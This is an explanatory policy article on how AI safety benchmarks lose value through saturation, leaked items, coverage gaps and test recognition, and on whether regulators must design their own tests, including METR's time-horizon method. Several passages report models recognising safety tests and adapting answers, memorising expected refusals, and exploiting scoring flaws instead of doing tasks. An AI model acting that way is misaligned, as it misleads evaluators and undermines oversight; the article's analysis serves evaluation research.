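# How AI safety tests go out of date, and whether regulators must be able to write new ones

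## The argument for a regulator that can write its own tests

An AI safety test checks whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. A tester gives the model tasks, such as correcting a faulty laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice computer network, and scores the results. Most tests are test suites, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with rules for scoring. A benchmark is a published suite that people use to compare models. Safety testing concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because new dangers are most likely to appear there first.

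Many safety tests are rule-out tests, meaning that testers treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because a model that answers every question in a virology exam may still be of little help to somebody at a laboratory bench.

AI safety tests go out of date as models improve, sometimes within months. Some researchers and policy writers have concluded that a regulator that can only run other people's tests will always be testing for outdated risks, and therefore needs permanent staff and facilities to design its own.

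How much an outdated test matters depends on what a government does with the result. If the government only wants to inform itself, for instance about whether a new model changes the threat to hospitals or banks, an outdated test misleads it. If it uses the score to decide which models fall under a rule, an outdated test can leave a dangerous model outside the law. The American Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to define a "covered frontier model" (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). A government may also delay or block a release until the developer has shown acceptable results, much as medicines regulators do with new drugs, but such powers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier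 developer, including the European Union, and finds that almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings.

### Four ways a fixed suite ages

The items can become too easy. Suppose a ministry owns 200 questions on troubleshooting in a microbiology laboratory, and the best model gets 30% of them right. Two years later, five models score between 94% and 96%, and most of the questions they still miss turn out to have wrong answer keys. The suite has reached saturation (the next section gives a formal measure), and the ministry cannot tell from the two-point spread which model knows more. The suite has lost its headroom, the distance between what the best current model can do and the hardest thing the test can measure. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a benchmark on which the top model scores 80% at launch as already dead, and recommends that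 frontier models start between 0.1% and 10%. Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, wants questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. A suite on which every model scores zero has plenty of headroom, but it cannot yet show how the models differ.

Test items, or close variants of them, can also leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a university posts fifty chemistry questions from a government suite, with worked answers, for a summer school. A developer's web crawler collects the page, and the next model scores twenty points higher without being any better at chemistry. Contamination happens even to carefully made tests such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that engineers selected from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*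 (2026) describes an audit in which the company probed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, all of them could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put easy items and leaked items into one formula. The power *d* of an item to tell models apart is

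d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the item's exposure, meaning how far it has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The curve φ peaks at zero, so an item is most informative when its difficulty sits right at the frontier. The validity of the whole suite is a weighted sum of *d* over its items. As *c* rises and the items stay the same, the easy ones drop out of the sum first and the hard ones later. Esposito and Zhang also let the noise in a score grow as validity falls: halve the validity and the variance of the noise quadruples. The shapes of the curves are assumptions, so the model explains why a fixed suite decays but gives no rate at which it does.

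New abilities can create coverage gaps, which are capabilities or risks that no test item measures. Suppose a police agency tests models with 300 questions about fraudulent emails. If a new model can hold a telephone conversation in a cloned voice, its score won't show it. To look for such gaps, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into the risk categories of the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research on its own. The six benchmarks mostly cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias, so the count shows how little a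 regulator could learn about loss of control from popular question sets, but not what specialist suites cover.

Finally, the model may recognise the test and give the answers its evaluators expect. Suppose an evaluator gives a model control of a fictitious firm's accounts to see whether it moves money without permission. If the firm has no past correspondence and its bank reports the same balance every day, the model may infer that the firm is not real and leave the money alone. This reveals little about what it would do with a real firm's money. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

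These faults can mislead a regulator in opposite directions. In a rule-out test, easy or leaked items drive scores up, and the regulator can no longer clear models that may be harmless. If the test has a coverage gap, or the model recognises that it is being tested, the result looks reassuring and the regulator clears a model that may be dangerous. Leaked items can also give false reassurance in tests of good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, because a model can memorise the expected refusals. Harder items restore headroom, but somebody has to devise a different kind of test to close a coverage gap.

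### Administering, commissioning and designing

Government bodies differ in how much of the work of testing they can do themselves. The least demanding task is running a test suite that somebody else wrote, which takes computers, access to the model and staff who know how to get the best performance out of it. A body with more expertise can decide what it needs to know, pay an outsider to write a suite, and judge whether the items would provide that information. The most demanding task is designing tests, which means writing items, checking them against qualified people and retiring them once they are out of date.

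*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded the role of each of the ten member institutes in three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. It uses the label "execution without design" for a body that runs tests others designed, and gives the EU AI Office as its example. It also separates authority over a test's framework from authority over its content. The framework covers what counts as harm, which scoring tools to use and how to analyse the results. Content covers only the tasks, data or languages that go into somebody else's framework, so supplying it is not test design in the sense that matters here. Kenya's institute supplied content in a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Its staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes leading the exercise, and the records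 do not show Kenya running any model.

The power to design a test is of little use without the means to run it. Adan and colleagues found that, across twelve African evaluation projects, control over design without control over computing, funding and model access never gave more than partial independence. They concede that this finding partly follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

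A regulator that commissions tests must still judge whether they are sound, which is difficult even for people who build models. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the new suite's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task. About 30% of all the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A regulator that commissions tests needs people who can do such an audit, and most of them could probably write tests as well.

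### The argument in steps

The case for going all the way to design runs as follows.

1. Fixed test suites lose information as models improve.
2. New kinds of ability appear that existing suites do not measure.
3. Formal rule-making is slower than both of these changes.
4. Whoever writes the tests decides which risks the regulator sees.
5. Therefore a regulator needs standing test-design capacity: permanent staff, money, computing power and model access for writing, checking and retiring tests, as distinct from running or commissioning them.

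In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that leading benchmarks often stop providing useful information in less than two years. By contrast, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects that the national-security test suites it wants the US government to build "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the staff who built them can move to other work. A test that sets a minimum standard, like a brake test for cars, can also stay useful when every product passes it.

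The coverage gaps that Prandi and colleagues counted support the premise about new abilities, at least for public benchmarks. However, open-ended trials in real settings, like those that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends, can reveal unforeseen behaviour, so it does not follow that somebody must write a test item for each ability in advance.

A recent American example supports the claim that rules are slow, but it also suggests that writing the tests is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a federal proposal for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and for covering in single sentences what would take years to build. A legislature can also work around its own slowness by requiring tests without specifying which ones.

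The premise about who writes the tests has the most to do with power. Esposito and Zhang point out that the organisation that designs a test suite decides which capabilities it covers, how much each one counts and when the suite is retired. That organisation can make the results misleading without falsifying a score, by leaving a subject out. Esposito and Zhang expect firms to try harder to influence the design as more depends on the scores. However, outsiders may write better tests than regulators. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design its criteria. Scale AI, which sells evaluation work, proposes that governments commission the tests and third parties build them.

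The conclusion does not apply to rules that need no capability test, such as duties to report serious incidents and prohibitions on particular uses of AI. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concern what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

Ageing test suites, new AI abilities and slow rulemaking show only that somebody must keep writing tests. The conclusion that the regulator must write them itself also depends on the premise about authorship and on an assumption that supporters seldom state, which is that a regulator able to commission and judge tests would still miss risks that one able to design them would catch.

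### From 2021 to 2026

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, set out an early version of the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI moves faster than traditional governance, and proposed that governments build their own infrastructure for measuring what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They said that doing this in-house would produce results suited to policy, train public servants in the technology and make governments less dependent on third parties. In their view, governments could subcontract parts of the work but should set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, because otherwise industry might capture the standards and "mark their own work".

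Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was in some ways more modest than the later ones. They wanted governments to test systems already on the market and to track new abilities through published research and benchmarks, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to company information. Much of the measurement would use researchers' existing benchmarks, but governments would create new measures where none existed. They hardly discussed tests going out of date, and wanted continual testing because developers keep updating their products.

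*Data-Centric Governance* (2023) raised the problem of leaks. A carmaker could hardly cheat a properly built crash test, but an AI developer can get a high score on almost any test by training on its data, so publishing the data makes the test useless. The paper proposed independent "evaluation authorities", which need not be part of government, to build tests and keep the data secure. *Certified Safe* (2024) would give this job to regulators. Under a scheme of government approval for frontier models, they would build up a stock of private evaluations to learn from and to check the experiments that firms report.

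By 2026, how tests go out of date had become a central concern. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to stop looking for a definitive benchmark and to fund the continuous development of new ones, with secret test sets and, in some cases, new questions every month. They want this work done outside the frontier laboratories, but accept non-profit evaluators doing it alongside government institutes.

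Taylor, who established the US government's AI testing centre, wants the centre to do more of the work, using engineers embedded with the companies' own teams. He opposes a rival plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the frontier laboratories, because it would place the testing inside the institutions being tested. Taylor also wants a public tier of tests beside the classified ones. He answers the worry about evasion by noting that the cryptographic algorithms protecting federal systems are public. This comparison works better for test methods than for individual questions, because a developer who has the questions can train on them, whereas knowing how a cipher works is not enough to break it. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend publishing the procedures while keeping questions still in use secret.

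## Sixty public benchmarks and how they stopped telling models apart

Leaderboards, which are public tables of models' scores on a benchmark, show whether the benchmark still separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used them to check sixty benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They started with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks in use. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then others of kinds that were still scarce, such as multilingual ones, so that they had enough of each kind to compare.

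The sixty include academic exams, competition mathematics, programming tasks, reading comprehension and a few tests of AI agents. They ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years. The selection probably leaves out some of the benchmarks that stopped distinguishing between models most quickly, because developers soon stop reporting a benchmark that every model passes, and nobody has much reason to keep its leaderboard up to date.

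### What counts as saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be due to chance, and are also near the maximum. If the top models are level but still far from the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. Suppose five models all score about 40% on a physics exam. The questions may be beyond current methods, or too vague for anybody to answer, and a new training method could spread the scores out again. If all five score 97%, the scores have hardly any room left to spread out.

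This definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines (the scores of qualified people on the same questions) are often missing, and because models can outscore people and still score differently from one another.

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model on a leaderboard with the fifth best. Let s₁ and s₅ be their scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and let *n* be the number of items. The standard error, which estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, is

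SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

The gap divided by its standard error is R, and the saturation index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a value very low if it is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

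For a benchmark with 400 items, √n is 20. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 91%, the standard error is about 0.080. The gap of 0.04 is half the standard error, so R is about 0.50 and S is about 0.78, which is high. If the scores are 60% and 30%, the standard error is 0.15, so R is 2 and S is about 0.02, which is low.

The formula uses the square root of *n*, whereas the textbook standard error of a score uses *n*, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest ones would seem almost free of noise and would hardly ever count as saturated. With all 400 items in the formula, the standard error for scores of 95% and 91% falls to 0.018 and S falls to 0.007, which moves the benchmark from "high" to "very low". When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated all sixty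 benchmarks this way, only 18.3% stayed in the same band, but the order from most to least saturated changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The bands are also a matter of choice. By the usual 95% standard, a gap is statistically significant if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an S below about 0.02. A benchmark can therefore be in the "low" band even if its top five models don't differ significantly. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22.

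The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close the top scores are to the benchmark's ceiling. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far, which automatically puts the best model at the ceiling. As a result, a stagnated benchmark gets the same high S as a saturated one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers update the questions regularly to limit leaks, S is 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. This matters for any regulator that plans to refresh its questions on a schedule, because new questions can keep leaked answers out of the scores and still fail to separate the models.

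### What the leaderboards showed

Of the sixty benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% had reached 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this trend is not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues ran a regression on age, size, format, language and other properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects. The regression accounted for about 88% of the variation in S, but some of that fit may be noise because it included so many properties and only sixty benchmarks.

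Keeping test sets private gave no detectable protection against saturation. Only four of the sixty benchmarks had private test sets, so the comparison could easily miss a large effect and is too weak to support the paper's advice against relying on secrecy. Secrecy also guards only against leaks, so a private benchmark can still be too easy.

Having experts put a benchmark together seems to slow saturation. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, mostly because they were sixteen months younger on average. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference.

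Larger benchmarks were less saturated too, but the formula produces part of this result. If the benchmark with scores of 95% and 91% had 6,400 items rather than 400, S would be 0.37 instead of 0.78, even though the models' scores would be just as close. Still, a longer test measures small differences more precisely. A regulator whose tests are starting to saturate could therefore write more questions of the same kind, which takes less ingenuity than inventing a new kind of test. But this would help little once the models answer nearly all such questions correctly.

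### Months or years

It is hard to tell from these figures how quickly benchmarks become saturated, because Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's age and saturation at one moment, but not when it became saturated. A four-year-old benchmark that became saturated after six months looks the same in their data as one of the same age that became saturated last month. The high share of young benchmarks that were saturated suggests that many reach that point within two years, though some may never have separated the leading models. Nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old were not saturated, but some of their leaderboards may lack the newest models.

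Scores with dates are more useful for this question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives two estimates of how long tests last. Its list of highlights says that tests meant to be hard for years reach saturation in months, while its main text says that harder tests "often remain useful for only a few years". The scores below, from Stanford HAI and from Akhtar and colleagues, fit the longer estimate somewhat better.

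| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% (March 2021) | 99.2% (models from 2025, on the MATH-500 subset) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.8% (November 2023) | 93.0% (2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | below 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |

GPQA Diamond comes closest to losing its usefulness within months. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, about a year after the benchmark appeared, beating the 81.2% scored by the experts who had checked the questions.

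A new version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, restored the differences between models' scores, but most of those differences had gone again about two years later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on the original MMLU. In 2024 researchers released MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions with ten answer options each, and the same two models were nine points apart on it. By early 2026 the best fifteen models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and just over 91%.

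The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built another replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, with Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes the exam, says they built it because models had passed 90% on MMLU and similar benchmarks. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, so early scores were bound to be low. This filtering also makes the later rise in scores look a little steeper than it was, because it kept some questions that a model got wrong only by chance and that another model may find easy.

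Faulty questions make it harder to tell when scores on a benchmark have reached their ceiling. Stanford HAI reports error rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But it labels the chart "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the fifty items that a screening method has flagged as most suspicious. If it means that here, the error rate across all of GSM8K is much lower than 42%.

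### Why replacement questions get more expensive

An example from materials science shows why Esposito and Zhang value items near the frontier. An older test, MaScQA, did not reveal a large difference in ability between two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which score 94.8% and 94.9% on it. The same models are 18.7 points apart on the harder materials research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026).

Difficulty alone is not enough to make a question useful for telling models apart, though. *FrontierMat* also checks whether the models that did well on a given problem did well on the rest, for each of the 177 problems on which six models' scores varied. For 73% of these problems they did, at least weakly. On the other 27%, the stronger models had no advantage. With only six models, some of that is chance, but somebody still has to check hard questions before trusting them.

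Esposito and Zhang treat a test suite as something like a machine that wears out and needs new parts. If B is the validity of the suite this year, its validity next year is

(1 − δ) × B + A

where δ is the share of validity lost over the year and A is what new items add. Suppose a suite loses half its validity each year. To stand still, its owner must add new items worth half the suite every year. If models start to improve faster and δ rises to two thirds, the owner must add two thirds.

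New items also become more expensive to write as models improve, because a useful item has to be near the limit of what the models can do. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises with its difficulty, and rises more steeply the harder the item is. For example, a question that today's models can't answer might take one chemist a day to write, and one that next year's models can't answer might take three specialists a week.

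They also expect private firms to spend too little on this work. A good benchmark helps rival developers, customers and governments as well as the firm that paid for it, and the firm cannot charge them all. This is an argument for public funding, though a government could give the money to a university or a company instead of a regulator.

The argument that test items become more expensive as AI models improve is stronger than the evidence for it. The evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI, and which therefore benefits if people believe that expert judgment is scarce. Esposito and Zhang used its records on more than a thousand people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour from this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest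 quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. But the records cover training tasks as well as evaluation, and higher pay for harder tasks does not show that the cost of test items rises as models improve.

Humanity's Last Exam provides a price from outside that company. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. That comes to $200 a question, excluding the organisers' work and the time of people who won nothing. The contributors also received group authorship of a paper in *Nature*. An agency that keeps its questions secret would find it harder to offer such credit and might have to pay more.

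### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Easy questions can also separate models that seem equally capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the results don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

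Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They then counted a group of variants as solved only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants. On the same questions, those five models now averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the spread between them grew from two points to twelve.

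Much of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, and errs at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. But a score of 97% makes occasional errors look negligible, even though they matter to someone who wants to run a model thousands of times without checking it. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped far less than it did on text.

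*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 17 harder programming tasks from engineering simulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

An attacker trying to break into a computer network can rerun the model until an attack works, so a regulator worried about attackers should look at the chance of at least one success in several tries. A model that is supposed to refuse to help with a bioweapon has to refuse every time, so there the regulator should look at how consistently it refuses. A suite that no longer seems to distinguish between models on single-try scores may still be useful if it is scored in one of these ways.

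### Ranking models and detecting a dangerous one

A company choosing a model to buy wants to know which one is best, so a benchmark on which the top five score about the same is of little use to it. A safety regulator usually wants to know whether a particular model could help somebody do serious harm. A test that serves one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

Suppose a regulator has a rule-out test of 400 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and has good evidence that a model scoring below 20% would be no help to an attacker. At first the best model scores 3% and the fifth best 1%. S is then 0.81, which is high saturation, because the scores are too close to show which of the five models is better. The test still works very well, because all five score below 20% and are cleared.

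Two years later the best model scores 60% and the fifth 30%. S has dropped to 0.02, and the test now ranks the models well. But it no longer works as a rule-out test for these five, because they all score above 20% and the regulator cannot clear any of them. After another two years all five score about 95%. S goes back up, but the regulator still cannot clear the five and still does not know whether they are dangerous. If a small firm brings in a weaker model that scores 10%, the regulator can still use the old test to clear it.

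Most of the sixty benchmarks measure knowledge, language, reasoning or programming, so the figure of 29 out of 60 does not estimate how many safety tests have failed. Even careful analysis of a leaderboard cannot show at what score a model becomes dangerous. A regulator has to learn that another way, for instance from experiments in which people attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

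Ranking models still has some value for a regulator. A large jump in score over the previous model is a good reason to examine a new model more closely before release, and a test on which both models score 95% cannot show such a jump.

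## Tests of long tasks done by AI agents

Most of the benchmarks on those leaderboards score a model's answers to set questions. Harder questions keep such a test useful as long as models improve only at answering questions. But developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, given them tools such as web search and a command line, and used them as agents. An agent is a model that acts in steps, sometimes for hours. Software carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Older tests captured these changes poorly or not at all.

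### Reasoning, tools and hours of work

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before it answers. Older exams record only the answer and don't specify how long a model may think, so the score depends on how much time the tester allows. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 49% in August 2024, and o1-mini, a reasoning model that came out a month later, at 60%. The early gains were uneven, since o1-preview, released at the same time as o1-mini, scored only 50%. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%.

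*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, succeeds half the time on problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer at once. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that with reasoning and tools the same model can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them is inexact, but a tester who saw only the quick answers would badly underrate the model.

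Tests without tools also don't measure what a model can look up or work out with software. A model that cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers unaided can write a line of code that does it. Progress may look slower on these tests, too. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on that set-up, and warns that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

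Newer tests have models carry out tasks on a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which uses ordinary software, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Time per task matters a good deal to people who use models for work, but written exams don't measure it.

In a long task, one error that the model fails to notice can spoil everything after it, whereas a wrong answer on a test of separate questions loses only one mark. If a model makes such an error in 2% of steps, it finishes a forty-step task about 45% of the time, and if it does so in 1% of steps, it finishes about 67% of the time. A test of the individual steps would show a rise from 98% to 99% and look saturated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to this kind of reliability and to recovery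 from mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

### How METR measures a time horizon

That paper introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how well AI models do long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

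To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, because one very slow person distorts it less than they would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure instead.

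Next, METR runs the model on every task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious runs to see whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, to the model's successes and failures. Let *p* be the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. Then

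ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. The number *a* is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) equals a/b, and

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

For example, a model with *b* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 480 minutes, or one working day, has *a* = 0.6 × log₂(480) = 5.344. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Solving for the task length gives log₂(t) = (5.344 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 6.597, so the 80% horizon is about 97 minutes. The 99% horizon on the same curve would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

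An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model can reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. On METR's first suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

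### Why the estimate fails at the top

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and a model completes 90% of them. If the success curve has a slope of *b* = 0.6, the horizon is roughly 200 hours. If the model completes 95% of them, the horizon is about 480 hours. With twenty such tasks, one more success raises the rate from 90% to 95%, and nobody has tested the model on anything close to 200 hours long. The slope matters as much. With *b* = 1 and 90% success, the horizon is 73 hours. If the model completes every long task every time, the data put no upper limit on its horizon.

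METR (2026) ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon it put at about 12 hours on a suite with no task over 30 hours. The model failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and pushed its far end outwards. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks mattered more, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

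Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute has met the same limit in its hacking tests.

### Three suites in twenty months

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version with 228 tasks, 31 of which took that long. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which means that two fifths of the original suite was removed or revised within a year. The main reasons were that the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

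The new suite changed the estimated time horizons of old models. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. The doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite better overall. A law that applied to every model with a horizon above three hours would have begun to cover GPT-5 in January, even though the model had not changed.

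The larger suite narrowed the intervals around recent estimates, but they widened again as models approached its limit.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

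In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from January and are probably somewhat high.

In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

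Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra dates from this update, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, if a suite's longest tasks were four times the best model's horizon, the horizon would reach them in about seven months.

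### Criticisms and METR's replies

Because the suites contain few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's score substantially. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or through training too closely on that kind of problem. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks in the suite that come from RE-Bench, a collection of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop is noise from the small number of tasks.

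The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. A regulator can therefore use the trend to plan when it will need longer tasks, but has much weaker grounds for writing a particular horizon into a rule.

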